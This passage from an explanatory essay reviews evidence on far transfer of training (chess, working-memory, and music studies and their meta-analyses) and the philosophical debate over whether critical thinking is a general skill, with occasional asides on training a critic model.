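| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

As with music lessons, most of the benefit of working-memory training disappeared when it was compared with active controls. Sala and Gobet concluded that placebo effects and similar flaws in the studies probably explained the reported cases of far transfer, and that researchers and policymakers should seriously consider stopping spending on the search for it.

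The case against chess was weaker than the case against the other two because it rested largely on analogy. Only one chess study had an active control group, and that study tested visual and spatial abilities rather than mathematics. In 2017 nobody knew how much of the 0.38 effect on mathematics would remain with a better control group.

### Chess against checkers and Go

Sala and Gobet therefore ran two experiments of their own in Italian primary schools. In the first, 53 children had 25 hours of chess lessons, 82 had 25 hours of checkers and 98 had only their usual lessons. All of them took a six-question mathematics test before and after. They also filled in a questionnaire about how they monitored their own thinking when they did mathematics, which is closer to critique than a mathematics score is. These are the scores afterwards, adjusted for age and for scores at the start:

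| Group | Mathematics (out of 6) | Self-monitoring (15 to 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1.64 | 52.4 |
| Checkers | 1.75 | 53.9 |
| Usual lessons | 1.83 | 53.6 |

The chess group came last on both measures, though the differences were small enough to be chance. Because the chess players did no better than even the children who played nothing, the result doesn't depend on whether checkers, which may also train planning, was a good placebo.

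The second experiment compared three classes, with 52 children in total. One class had 15 hours of chess and another had 15 hours of Go, both in place of some mathematics and science lessons, while the third had only ordinary lessons. Afterwards, the chess class scored 2.30 in mathematics, the Go class 1.63 and the class with ordinary lessons 2.60. The classes did not differ in self-monitoring. Because there was only one class per group, a good or bad teacher could account for gaps of this size.

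Neither experiment could have detected a subtle benefit. The mathematics test was short, and most children got fewer than half the questions right. The questionnaire recorded what children of eight or nine believed about their own thinking, and a child who reports checking every answer may not do so.

### A hundred English schools

In the largest test, Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2016, *Chess in Schools*) recruited 100 primary schools in England, with 4,009 Year 5 pupils aged nine or ten, and randomly chose which schools would have chess lessons. In those schools, experienced chess players taught the children for 30 hours over the 2013/14 school year, usually in time that would have gone to subjects such as music or physical education. The other schools carried on as normal.

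The researchers measured attainment a year after the lessons ended, using the national examinations that pupils in England sit at the end of primary school. They found no evidence that chess had improved results in mathematics, reading or science. Children from poorer families, identified by their entitlement to free school meals, did not benefit either.

The control group was passive, which normally makes training look more effective than it is. Pupils in the chess schools had a new activity and an enthusiastic visitor, and half of them said they liked the lessons a lot, but even with these advantages their marks showed no benefit. Their teachers nevertheless thought chess had improved the children's skills and behaviour. Teachers' impressions are therefore weak evidence that chess works, although several other studies depend on them.

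A null result can also mean that a trial was too imprecise to detect an effect. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (2019) examined 141 large randomised trials in schools. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, and the average confidence interval was 0.30 wide, or roughly 0.15 on either side of the estimate. If the English trial was about as precise, its result rules out an effect as large as the 0.38 from the earlier chess studies but is compatible with a benefit of 0.1.

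### Were the lessons too few, or the test too late?

In *School Chess Fails PR Test*, the chess grandmaster Ian Rogers replied that 30 hours of lessons was too little and that the quality of the teaching had varied. Jerrim and colleagues partly agreed about the teaching, reporting that some tutors struggled to manage a class. The complaint about hours is harder to defend, because the earlier studies had found benefits from courses of about the same length. If 30 hours is too little to improve mathematics, something else, such as the placebo effect, must explain those benefits.

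The delay is a better objection, because a year without lessons could have erased a real gain. Sala and Gobet also suspected a ceiling effect, in which many pupils scored too high for the examination to show an improvement. According to Islam and colleagues, nearly half the children in both groups already played some chess before the trial, so the lessons may have added less than they would for complete beginners.

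Islam and colleagues tested beginners, few of whom had known the rules of chess. They randomly divided 16 primary schools in rural Bangladesh into two groups, and pupils in one group had about 30 hours of chess over three weeks. Nine or ten months later, 94% of the chess pupils said they had played a classmate in the past week, so by then many had practiced for far more than 30 hours.

On a mathematics test straight after the course, the chess pupils were not significantly better than the others. In the national examination at the end of the year, they were ahead by 0.71 points on a five-point scale. Taken alone, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But the researchers had tested many outcomes, which made it likelier that one would look impressive by luck, and the result was no longer significant after they corrected for this. It is the most encouraging recent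 finding for chess and mathematics, but it comes from only 16 schools. If the effect is real, it grew with continued play rather than fading, which would make the delay in England a less convincing explanation for the result there.

### Were school marks the wrong measure?

Chess might improve concentration or self-control without improving exam results. Islam and colleagues looked for such effects and found none on attention or creativity, but they did find one on attitudes to risk, which held up after the correction. The children chose between a safe reward of five tokens and a series of gambles, the riskiest of which paid fifteen tokens or nothing on a coin toss. Months after the course, the chess pupils put more of their tokens at risk.

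Franklin expected chess to teach caution, but the chess pupils became more inclined to choose the bold gamble. That gamble was worth more on average (7.5 tokens), so they may have become better at weighing odds, or simply more willing to gamble. This change in preference is not evidence that they became better at noticing mistakes.

A small Spanish study, *Effect of a Chess Training Program* (Baig, Rostan and Saurina, 2025), reported broader benefits. It compared 20 children who took a 48-hour chess workshop with 20 who took workshops in subjects such as cooking or technology. Teachers rated the chess group as improved in every category of a standard questionnaire, including planning and self-monitoring, but parents saw no such change.

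The children had chosen their own workshops. Teachers rated those who chose chess 12 points below the others in flexibility at the start, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, and 6 points below at the end. Children with unusually poor ratings tend to get better ones next time whatever they do, an effect known as regression to the mean.

*Cognitive Enrichment and Human Capital* (Byambaa, 2025) describes the plan for a better-designed trial in Malawi. The trial randomly assigns classes to 24 hours of chess, the same schedule of extra lessons with a teacher, or nothing, and measures thinking skills and wellbeing as well as school results. It covers 40 schools, enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but probably not one of 0.1.

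These studies show that chess lessons do little for school marks and have no clear effect on attention. The evidence on the habit of checking is thinner and comes mostly from questionnaires. None of the studies gave children a faulty piece of work and asked what was wrong with it.

### Teaching the connection

Sala and Gobet suggested that chess lessons might work better if teachers made the links with mathematics explicit. For example, teachers can use the squares of a chessboard to introduce coordinates, and the king's moves to show that there is more than one way to measure distance.

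*Can Chess Improve Math Skills?*, a conference paper from April 2026, reports a trial of this approach in four American schools with many low-income pupils. The researchers randomly assigned 42 classrooms to a control group or to 32 weekly chess lessons with explicit links to patterns, geometry and graphs. The overall effects narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06 to 0.08). Fourth-graders in the chess classes gained significantly in graphs and patterns, but the trial compared several topics and year groups, so one or two such results could easily be due to chance.

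Even a clear success would not support the original claim. Children who plot points on a chessboard are practising coordinates, so an improvement at graphs would be near transfer from the mathematics in the lesson. Gick and Holyoak's students likewise did much better once they were told that the general's story was relevant to the tumour problem. The equivalent for a critic trained on proofs would be to add faulty memos to its training and point out the errors that proofs and memos share. The critic would then be learning to criticise memos directly, and its developers would need people who can reliably identify a memo's errors.

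## Working-memory training and intelligence

Advocates of chess hoped that playing it would also strengthen memory and attention. Working-memory training tries to strengthen memory directly. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind for a short time while using it, as people do when they carry a digit in mental arithmetic. According to *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity*, it contributes to virtually all thinking, problem-solving and understanding of language. The official reviewing the crime memo needs working memory to keep a claim from the first page in mind while checking it against a table on the fifth.

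If training could enlarge working memory, it should improve every kind of reasoning, including critique. The trained task and the new one would not need to share a subject or a rule, because both would draw on the same capacity. In Thorndike's terms, that capacity would be an identical element of almost every task.

People with more working memory tend to score higher on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *Enhancing Intelligence* attributes this to a shared limit on how many items, and relationships between them, a person can keep in mind at once. But Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013), in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, point out that the two abilities share only about half of their variation. Training might therefore improve only the part of working memory that is unrelated to fluid intelligence.

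### The dual n-back task

The best-known training program is a computer game called the dual n-back. Every three seconds the player hears a letter and sees a square in one of eight positions on the screen. The player has to decide whether the letter is the same as the one *n* steps earlier, and whether the square is in the same position as *n* steps earlier. With *n* = 2, a game might begin like this:

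| Step | Letter | Position of square | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | Top left | None |
| 2 | R | Bottom right | None |
| 3 | K | Top right | Letter matches step 1 |
| 4 | T | Bottom right | Position matches step 2 |
| 5 | K | Top right | Both match step 3 |

At each step the player must remember the new pair, compare it with an old one and then discard the oldest. The game gets harder as the player improves. In the version Redick and colleagues used, *n* rose by one after a round with more than 90% accuracy and fell by one after a round with less than 70%. A session of 20 rounds takes about half an hour.

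Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, reported that the game improved young adults' scores on intelligence tests. The tests showed a grid of abstract shapes with one missing, and people chose the shape that completed the pattern. Those who trained for 8 to 19 days improved more than passive control groups, and those who trained longest gained most. Jaeggi and colleagues stressed that the game was "entirely different from the intelligence test itself", which would make this far transfer. Several companies were already selling the game as brain training, or soon would be.

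### Four small experiments and a larger one

The main result combined four experiments, one for each length of training. When Redick and colleagues looked at them separately, two showed a benefit and two did not. Some groups had only seven or eight people. The claim that more training produced more intelligence depended on comparing these groups with one another, but the experiments used different tests, and the 19-day group had 20 minutes for a test that the 12-day and 17-day groups had to take in 10.

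Redick and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 73 young adults. Twenty-four had 20 sessions of the dual n-back, 20 had no training, and 29 had 20 sessions of a search game, in which they looked for a letter F among Es and Ts and reported which way it faced. The search game was a good placebo because, like the n-back, it got harder as people improved, and earlier research had found that success at this kind of search does not depend on working memory.

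Everyone took 17 tests before, during and after the training. Both trained groups improved at the game they practiced, and 22 of the 24 dual n-back players reached a higher *n* in their last session than in their first. But the three groups did not differ significantly in their progress on any of the 17 tests.

Two of those tests partly resemble critique. In one, people had to find the set of letters that broke a rule the other four sets followed. In the other, they had to identify which conclusion must follow from a short passage. Most people got nearly all six questions on the passage test right before training, so their scores could hardly have improved. Scores on the letter test had more room to improve but still showed no benefit from training.

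Some players thought the game had helped them. Ten of the 23 who answered the survey said it had changed how they went about their daily activities, compared with 5 of 49 people in the other two groups. One wrote that their multitasking had improved, although the game produced no benefit on the three tests of multitasking. Like the teachers' impressions in the English chess trial, the players' impressions are poor evidence of a benefit.

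The experiment was large enough to detect an effect as large as earlier studies had reported, but it could have missed a small one. Other trials had similar results. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, young adults who had 20 sessions of the dual n-back were still better at it six months later, but they were no better at anything else the researchers tested. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* found no benefit from six weeks of online training compared with either an active or a passive control group.

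Such failures could mean either that working memory does little to cause good reasoning or that the training never improved working memory. *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* warns that researchers often cannot tell which is true. Redick and colleagues' experiment has this problem, because the dual n-back players did not improve on two other tests of working memory either, so they may only have become better at the dual n-back.

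*Training Working Memory for Two Years* is therefore a better test of the hypothesis. Researchers paid people to complete 40 hours of training over two years, and their working memory improved substantially. Their fluid intelligence, measured across several tasks, rose by only 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52).

### Why two teams got different averages

In 2015 Jacky Au, Susanne Jaeggi and others pooled the studies of n-back training in healthy young adults. They found that the training raised fluid intelligence by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme reanalysed the evidence and got 0.13. When they counted only studies with active control groups, the average fell to 0.09, too small to distinguish from chance.

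According to the Psychonomic Society's *Training of intelligence*, Melby-Lervåg and Hulme argued that Au and colleagues had left out eligible studies, not corrected for differences between the groups before training, and not separated active from passive control groups strictly enough.

To see why the starting scores matter, suppose that a trained group rises from 10 points to 12 and a control group from 9 to 11, with a standard deviation of 4. There are two ways to calculate the effect:

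- From final scores alone: (12 − 11) ÷ 4 = 0.25
- From gains: ((12 − 10) − (11 − 9)) ÷ 4 = 0

Comparing final scores counts any lead the trained group already had as an effect of the training. Au and colleagues had used final scores, so the complaint was reasonable. But when they recalculated their average from gains, it was still 0.24. The differences in starting scores evidently went in both directions and cancelled out.

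The gap came mostly from decisions about which comparisons to include. In one study, three groups practised versions of the n-back, while an active control group practised remembering sequences of positions. Au and colleagues left out this control group because its members were also training their working memory. Melby-Lervåg and Hulme included it, and counted it three times, once against each n-back group. They also included a study of 173 people with a slightly negative result, although Au and colleagues objected that nobody in it had done n-back training. Melby-Lervåg and Hulme had 39 comparisons in total, and Au and colleagues had 24.

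The two teams agreed that training looked better in studies with passive control groups, but they disagreed about the reason. If placebo effects were responsible, active control groups should improve more than passive ones. Au and colleagues found no sign of this. Passive control groups gained 0.28 standard deviations and active ones 0.08, and in four studies that included both kinds, the two did about equally well. The trained groups, however, improved more in the studies with passive controls, for reasons that were unclear. Those studies also tended to pay participants less and to take place outside the United States.

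This is a good argument against the simplest placebo explanation. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2021), in *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects*, also tested one suspected source of placebo gains and found that people who believed intelligence can grow improved no more than people who believed it is fixed, though the training lasted only an hour. But Au and colleagues' argument does not show that the n-back works. If trained people do better in one set of studies for reasons nobody can identify, an average that includes those studies is hard to trust.

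Jaeggi had led the original study and Thomas Redick the failed replication, so both had a stake in the answer. Redick joined Melby-Lervåg and Hulme for a larger meta-analysis, *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* (2016), which pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications on all kinds of working-memory training. People reliably improved on other tests of working memory, but they showed no convincing improvement in reasoning, verbal ability, reading or arithmetic compared with active control groups.

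In the same analysis, studies with larger gains in working memory did not have larger gains on these distant tests. Comparisons between studies are rough because the studies differ in many ways at once, but this result is some evidence against the original hypothesis that gains in working memory cause gains in reasoning.

### A meta-analysis of meta-analyses

An overall average could be misleading if training works for children but not for adults, or if music training works but video game training does not. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) checked for such differences in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, using a second-order meta-analysis, which pools the results of other meta-analyses. They included only studies that had a control group, tested participants before training and did not let them choose their group. This left 332 samples with 21,968 people.

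They built three statistical models. The first covered the effect of working-memory training on memory tests (near transfer), and the second its effect on tests of abilities such as reasoning and language (far transfer). Both compared four groups: typically developing children, children with learning disabilities, adults and older adults. The third model added far transfer from video games, music, chess and "exergames", which combine mental training with physical exercise. These are the average effects in standard deviations:

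| Model | Samples | All studies | Corrected for publication bias | Active controls only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Working memory, near transfer | 99 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 2. Working memory, far transfer | 119 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 3. All programmes, far transfer | 233 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Near transfer remained after both corrections. It was largest for typically developing children, at 0.49, and much smaller for adults (0.14) and older adults (0.16). Sala and colleagues doubt that even the children gained any memory capacity. They think people learned how to do a certain type of memory test, because a real increase in capacity should have improved their reasoning as well.

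To find out whether the programmes really differed, they compared the spread of the averages with the spread that chance would produce:

true variance = observed variance − variance expected from chance

For near transfer, before any corrections, the observed variance between the four groups was 0.0112, of which chance would have produced 0.0028. The remaining 0.0084 suggests that some groups benefit more than others. For far transfer, the four averages were all 0.12 or 0.13, closer together than chance alone would usually make them, so there was no sign that the groups differed. Adding the other programmes did not change this, and Sala and colleagues concluded that the lack of far transfer is "an invariant of human cognition".

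The estimate for chess also fell. Eighteen of the 24 studies in Sala and Gobet's earlier meta-analysis did not meet the stricter criteria, often because the children had chosen to play chess or had taken no test beforehand. The remaining six studies and three others had an average effect of 0.13 instead of 0.34, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.27.

### Correcting for unpublished studies

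Publication bias arises because researchers and journals are more likely to publish significant results than null ones. The problem is serious in this field because the studies are small. The typical group had about 20 people, which is enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.3 would take about 175 people in each group. A small study that finds a significant effect has therefore probably overestimated it, while similar studies that found no significant effect may never have been published.

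Researchers can look for this bias by comparing small studies with large ones. The main method that Sala and colleagues used fits a straight line through the results:

effect size = *a* + *b* × standard error

The standard error measures how imprecise a study is, so it is large in small studies. If small studies report larger effects, *b* is positive. The corrected estimate is *a*, the effect the line predicts for a study so large that its standard error is zero. A variant uses the square of the standard error instead.

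The corrections can go too far. Action video games had an average effect of 0.08 in adults, which the straight-line method corrected to −0.42. That would mean the games seriously impair people's thinking. Sala and colleagues assumed that no training truly lowers scores, so they rejected the corrected figure. They instead used trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the results look symmetrical, and got estimates close to zero.

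When the straight-line method found no clear effect, they generally used whichever estimate was closest to zero. For working-memory training in typically developing children, with active controls, the uncorrected effect was 0.01 and the three corrected ones were 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, so they used 0.01. This rule pushes every programme's estimate towards zero and may make the programmes look more alike than they are, so the last column of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. But the column before it doesn't depend on the rule, and its far-transfer effects are only 0.03 and 0.04.

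### The dispute over music lessons

Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, pointed out that some control groups in studies of music lessons had practised the tested skill, as a debating club would in the proof course example. Some practised recognising the sounds that make up words, and then took a test on those sounds along with the music group. The test measured near transfer for the control group and far transfer for the music group. If the two groups did equally well, the music lessons had helped as much as direct practice, but a meta-analysis would record an effect of zero.

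Bigand and Tillmann reanalysed a 2020 meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet of 54 music studies, many of which were also in the 2019 analysis. The 2020 meta-analysis had found an effect of 0.23 against passive controls and 0.06 against active ones. Sala and Gobet had removed tests of musical skill because these would have given the music groups the advantage of near transfer, but they had kept the tests that gave control groups the same advantage.

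Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 such results, 18 of them about the sounds in words. They also removed studies with no test before training and seven results that distorted the average. The remaining studies had an average effect of 0.23, with a confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.33.

Bigand and Tillmann also challenged the claim that the benefit disappears when researchers assign children to groups at random. Sala and Gobet had found this among the studies with passive controls, after removing five results with an unusually strong influence on the average. Bigand and Tillmann ran the same program and found nine such results. With those nine removed, randomised and non-randomised studies no longer differed significantly.

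They are right about the unfair comparisons, and their criticism also applies to the music studies in the 2019 analysis. But their own estimate of 0.23 combines active and passive control groups and isn't corrected for publication bias. They found no significant difference between the two types of control group (p = 0.16), but this is weak evidence that none exists, because real differences often fail to reach significance when there are few studies. Ruling out placebo effects would require a clear benefit in the fair active comparisons alone.

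In the 21 results that Bigand and Tillmann removed, the music groups did 0.13 standard deviations worse than children who had practised something close to the test. Bigand and Tillmann suggest that music lessons can compete with direct practice. But the data come from only eight studies and are also consistent with a deficit as large as 0.35.

Two other meta-analyses that they cite found effects of 0.26 and 0.28 for music. The teams again disagree partly because they chose to count different results. The meta-analysis that found 0.28 included six results between 0.37 and 0.78 from one study of young children, while Sala and Gobet included a single result of 0.19 from the same study.

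### What a null average says about one programme

When Sala and colleagues pooled every far-transfer study with an active control group, the average effect was 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07. That is precise enough to reject the idea that demanding mental exercise generally makes people noticeably better at reasoning. The evidence on particular programmes is much less precise. These figures also come from studies with active controls, before any correction for publication bias:

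| Programme | Samples | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, adults | 27 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.17 |
| Action video games, adults | 25 | 0.10 | −0.02 to 0.21 |
| Music, children | 18 | 0.03 | −0.10 to 0.15 |
| Exergames, older adults | 8 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.17 |
| Chess, children | 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 |

The chess studies are compatible with either no benefit or one that many schools would want. The average across all programmes makes a large benefit from chess less likely, but only if chess resembles the other programmes.

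An average can hide differences between people as well as between programmes. In a 2011 study, Jaeggi and others found that n-back training improved fluid intelligence only in the children who had improved most at the game. *Working memory training shows immediate and long-term effects on cognitive performance* divided its trainees in the same way and found no such effect. Even if the pattern were reliable, it would raise the problem of self-selection again, because children who improve quickly at a difficult game may differ from the others in motivation or ability.

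Sala and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, their findings apply only to the programmes and populations they examined. They also measured effects immediately after training, so they would have missed any benefit that took months to appear. The programmes they pooled mostly had people practise a demanding activity in the hope of improving a general ability, whereas Fong and colleagues taught a specific rule about sample size. The failure of dual n-back training is therefore only weak evidence against teaching people, or models, rules for finding faults in an argument.

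## Is critical thinking one skill or many?

Courses in critical thinking teach general rules for finding faults in arguments, such as checking whether the conclusion follows from the reasons. California's state university system has required every undergraduate to take one since 1980, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking*. The courses are based on the assumption that the same rules will help with a scientific paper, a newspaper column and a memo on crime.

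Philosophers of education have argued since the early 1980s about whether critical thinking is general. Generalists think it is largely a skill, or a set of skills, that works in any field. Specifists think each field has its own kind of critical thinking. If the specifists are right, training a model to criticise proofs teaches it little about criticising work in other fields.

### McPeck's argument

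John McPeck, who taught at the University of Western Ontario, made the best-known case for the specifists in *Critical Thinking and Education* (1981) and developed it in a second book in 1990. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Thinking is always about something in particular.
2. Fields differ in what they count as a good reason.
3. People who judge badly usually lack knowledge of the subject rather than skill in logic.
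4. Therefore no general skill of critical thinking exists, and no course can teach one.

McPeck relied heavily on the claim that thinking is always about something, from which he concluded that "there is no generalized skill properly called critical thinking". Paul (1985) objected in *McPeck's Mistakes* that writing is also always about something, yet nobody thinks this makes general writing skills impossible. Davies (2013) makes the same point about printing in *Critical thinking and the disciplines reconsidered*. Every print job has particular contents, but one machine can print both a recipe and a contract.

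These objections are sound. Even if every act of thinking has an object, acts with different objects may use the same skill. The premise shows only that people must practise and display any general skill on particular material, which generalists accept.

In *Paul's Critique of Critical Thinking and Education*, McPeck (1985) replied that thinking and writing are different concepts, and that even good writing depends mostly on understanding the subject. He added that criticising something takes more understanding than just thinking about it. That seems right, since many people can think about a vaccine trial without knowing enough to criticise it. This shows that a critic needs knowledge, but it doesn't show that knowledge is enough.

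### Speed, summits and skills

McPeck, in *The Evaluation of Critical Thinking Programs*, compares general reasoning ability with being "generally speedy". People can be quick at running, typing or changing a car's silencer, but we don't assume that a single skill of speed explains all three. The comparison is a useful warning that one phrase may cover many skills, but whether "general reasoning ability" does so is an empirical question. If fast typists were usually fast runners too, we would look for a common cause.

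McPeck himself treats the existence of a general reasoning ability as a question of fact when he cites psychologists who searched for one and did not find it. He also allows that general intelligence may be an exception. Neither the citation nor the exception would make sense if the idea of a general ability were incoherent, as he claims elsewhere in the same paper.

McPeck has a better argument about tests. Tests of critical thinking claim to measure abilities such as recognising unstated assumptions, but he points out that these phrases describe achievements, which people can reach in different ways. One reader may spot a missing assumption by knowing the subject, and another by going through the argument line by line. They get the same mark, but only the second reader is likely to do as well on an unfamiliar subject. For the same reason, we can't tell from a critic model's high score on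 proofs whether it would do as well in other domains.

Adler (1991), in *Critical Thinking, A Deflated Defense*, agrees with McPeck that no single skill of critical thinking exists, but denies that this makes critical thinking courses pointless. People may have many smaller skills, each useful in several fields. Adler argues that a course is worth having if it makes students significantly better at their other studies or at their duties as citizens, after allowing for what they gave up to take it. Fong and colleagues' lesson on sample size taught one such skill. It was narrower than a general ability to think, but it helped people reason about both slot machines and choosing a college.

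### Are most errors errors of knowledge?

McPeck thought that uncritical students suffer from "a general lack of education in the traditional sense". Analysing an argument mainly shows whether the conclusion follows from the premises. In practice, he argued, it is more important, and harder, to find out whether the premises are true. The memo on crime could contain valid reasoning from police figures and still be wrong because the police had changed how they record assaults, which logic alone would not reveal.

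Other mistakes don't fit this account. Fong and colleagues' questions contained the facts people needed, and the lesson on sample size improved their answers without teaching them anything new about gambling. McPeck could reply that people had gained knowledge of statistics. But if "knowledge" includes rules that apply to gambling, sport and college choice alike, his premise no longer counts against teaching general rules.

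McPeck's remedy was a broad liberal education, including the philosophy of each subject, which examines how that subject establishes its facts. Paul objected that most real problems do not belong to one subject. Alcoholism, for example, may be a disease, a crime, a moral failing or an escape. McPeck agreed but answered that each question about it still belongs to a particular field. Sociologists can find out how common it is, and moral philosophers can discuss whether it is wrong. He compared an educated person to a crab, which uses pincers, antennae and several kinds of legs on a single problem.

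Some problems also require combining knowledge from several fields. If a city is considering hiring more police officers, an economist might estimate how many burglaries they would prevent, and a lawyer might say which searches are legal. A city official still has to decide which of these questions matter and how to combine the answers. Paul thought people most needed general critical skills for this kind of decision, because no specialist has the authority to make it for them.

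### Ennis on abilities and dispositions

McPeck's main target was Robert Ennis, a philosopher of education who published an influential list of critical-thinking skills in 1962. The latest version of the list, *The Nature of Critical Thinking* (Ennis, 2011), defines critical thinking as "reasonable and reflective thinking focused on deciding what to believe or do". The 15 abilities it lists include identifying the conclusion of an argument, judging the credibility of a source, judging whether data are typical, and seeking other explanations for the evidence. Ennis considers three of the 15 helpful but not essential.

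Ennis lists dispositions separately from abilities. An ability is something a person can do, while a disposition is a tendency to do it without being told. Someone may be able to think of another explanation for a rise in crime but never bother to. According to Ennis, ideal critical thinkers look for alternatives, try to be well informed, and endorse a claim only as far as the available information justifies it. Including the effort to be well informed is a partial concession to McPeck, since it makes acquiring knowledge part of thinking critically.

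Siegel (1993), in *Not by Skill Alone*, also argues, against a rival view, that critical thinking requires character as well as skill. The distinction matters for measuring transfer. Many of Gick and Holyoak's students could use the general's method on the tumour but did so only after a hint. Likewise, a test that tells people to look for errors would measure whether they can find them, but not whether they look for them unprompted.

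Ennis says that his outline depicts these abilities but does not defend them, so McPeck's point about achievements still applies to it. Listing "judge the credibility of a source" as an ability doesn't show whether it is one skill or several.

In 1989 Ennis helped the debate more by separating three claims that specifists had tended to run together:

| Ennis's name for it | The claim |
|---|---|
| Domain specificity | People need background knowledge to think critically about a subject |
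| Epistemological specificity | Fields have different standards for justifying a conclusion |
| Conceptual specificity | The very idea of general critical thinking makes no sense |

He thought the claims about knowledge and standards contained valuable insights. Someone can accept both and still teach general critical thinking, as long as students also learn the subjects they will apply it to. Only the conceptual claim rules this out, and it depends on a weak inference that because critical thinking is always about something, nothing about it is general.

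Ennis also complained that all three claims rest on the vague words "domain", "field" and "subject". McPeck's examples of domains are as broad as mathematics, science, literature and morality. If science is one domain, a skill that works in both physics and medicine is domain-specific by his definition, though most people would call it fairly general. If physics and medicine are separate domains, McPeck has to show that they share no patterns of reasoning, which is much harder to believe.

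### Standards that hold everywhere

Harvey Siegel, another philosopher of education, describes a critical thinker as someone who is "appropriately moved by reasons". Matthews, reviewing Siegel's work, explains that this requires understanding the principles for assessing reasons. Some of those principles belong to particular subjects, as McPeck says, but others apply whatever the subject. One is non-circularity, the rule that an argument, whether in a proof or a policy memo, must not assume what it sets out to prove.

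This is a good answer to the claim that fields differ in what they count as a good reason, because fields can differ in many of their standards and share the rest. McPeck, whom Adler quotes, called the shared advice "hollow" because everyone already knows that conclusions should follow from the premises and that people should not contradict themselves. Adler replied that such advice is useless only to people who find it obvious and act on it, and many students do not.

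But knowing the principle may not be enough to apply it. Suppose a historian dates a manuscript to the ninth century by its handwriting. If scholars originally dated that style of handwriting from the same manuscript, the argument is circular. Any competent reader would reject it once told this, but only someone who knew how scholars had dated the style could spot the problem. Siegel is right that the rule against circular arguments is general, but finding a violation can take specialised knowledge, as McPeck rightly argues.

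### Moore and Davies

Tim Moore, an Australian researcher, defended the specifists by asking academics what they meant by critical thinking. For a 2011 paper, he interviewed about six in each of three disciplines. As Davies recounts, one philosopher described telling people that their reasons did not support their conclusion. A historian talked about organising sources to build a picture of the past. A literary scholar said that people teaching Shakespeare ask why his plays have value and how that value comes through, never whether he was a deficient playwright.

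In *Critical thinking*, Moore reports that academics in history, philosophy and cultural studies use the term in at least seven senses, including scepticism, originality and sensitive reading. He thinks that what generalists teach is another specialised way of talking, suited to verdicts such as "valid" and "invalid". A reviewer who calls a study of Cambodian refugees vivid is making a different kind of judgment, since a study can be more or less vivid. Moore concludes that students need to learn to move between different ways of being critical.

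Davies answers that people can use a word differently even when the thing it refers to is the same. Americans and Chinese may talk about human rights in different ways, but this alone doesn't rule out universal human rights. He is right that about 18 interviews cannot settle what critical thinking is. The interviews do suggest that a literary scholar and a philosopher would look for different things in the same text, so a critic trained by one might not meet the other's expectations.

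Davies (2006), in *An 'infusion' approach to critical thinking*, argued that treating critical thinking as either one universal skill or many local ones is a false choice. General principles determine whether a conclusion follows, and each discipline supplies its own premises, language and ways of using those principles. Teachers can therefore "infuse" general reasoning into their subject teaching. To show that the general principles apply widely, Davies rewrote the review of the refugee study as numbered premises and conclusions.

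By 2013 Davies was making a stronger claim, that general reasoning explains the critical thinking of any discipline "without residue". One of his examples is a speech arguing that Hamlet must die and go before God. Davies diagrams its premises and says that nothing critical is missing. He attributes the speech to Shakespeare, but it is a pastiche that mixes phrases from *Hamlet* with "the most unkindest cut of all", from *Julius Caesar*. The diagram represents the inferences correctly, but it doesn't show that the text isn't genuine. A literary scholar would probably have noticed that first. This supports Davies's earlier position, that critics need both general principles and knowledge of the field, more than his later one.

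### The same complaint in two fields

One item on Ennis's list is judging whether data are typical, so the complaint "the sample is unrepresentative" should be a good example of a general criticism. It could be made, for instance, if a company tested a blood-pressure drug on 2,000 patients aged 40 to 60 and declared it safe for all adults.

The novel is Albert Camus's *L'Étranger*, which Davies also discusses. Its narrator, Meursault, begins by saying that his mother died today, or perhaps yesterday, he doesn't know. Davies infers from these two sentences that Meursault is an insensitive son. A critic could make the same complaint about both conclusions:

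| | Drug trial | Reading of the novel |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The drug is safe for all adults | Meursault is insensitive |
| Evidence | Patients aged 40 to 60 | The two opening sentences |
| Shared complaint | The conclusion goes beyond the evidence, and the evidence left out may differ | The same |
| What the field adds | Older patients often have weaker kidneys and take other drugs | The telegram announcing the death did not say which day it happened |
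| Remedy | Test the drug on older patients | Read the passage against the rest of the book |

The shared part of the skill is asking whether the evidence left out could change the conclusion. Anyone who has learned to ask this can raise a reasonable doubt in either case, but making the doubt a useful criticism requires knowing what was left out and why it matters. A doctor would think of the kidneys. A reader of French might add that Meursault calls his mother *maman*, an affectionate word closer to "Mum" than to the "my mother" of Davies's translation.

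Medicine and literary criticism also have different standards for what makes a sample representative. Medical researchers want participants who resemble the patients who will take the drug. In a novel, some passages matter far more than others, so a random selection of sentences would be a poor basis for interpreting it, and a literary critic may reasonably build a reading on a single word. Someone who applied the medical standard to literary criticism would wrongly object to a great deal of good work.

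A larger sample of Meursault's behaviour would not settle the matter either. He does not cry at the funeral, and he goes to see a comedy the next day, which seems to support Davies. But when Meursault is later tried for murder, the prosecutor uses this behaviour to persuade the jury that he is a monster. A literary scholar would ask whether Camus wants readers to share the prosecutor's inference or distrust it, a kind of question that doctors have no reason to ask about a blood-pressure reading.

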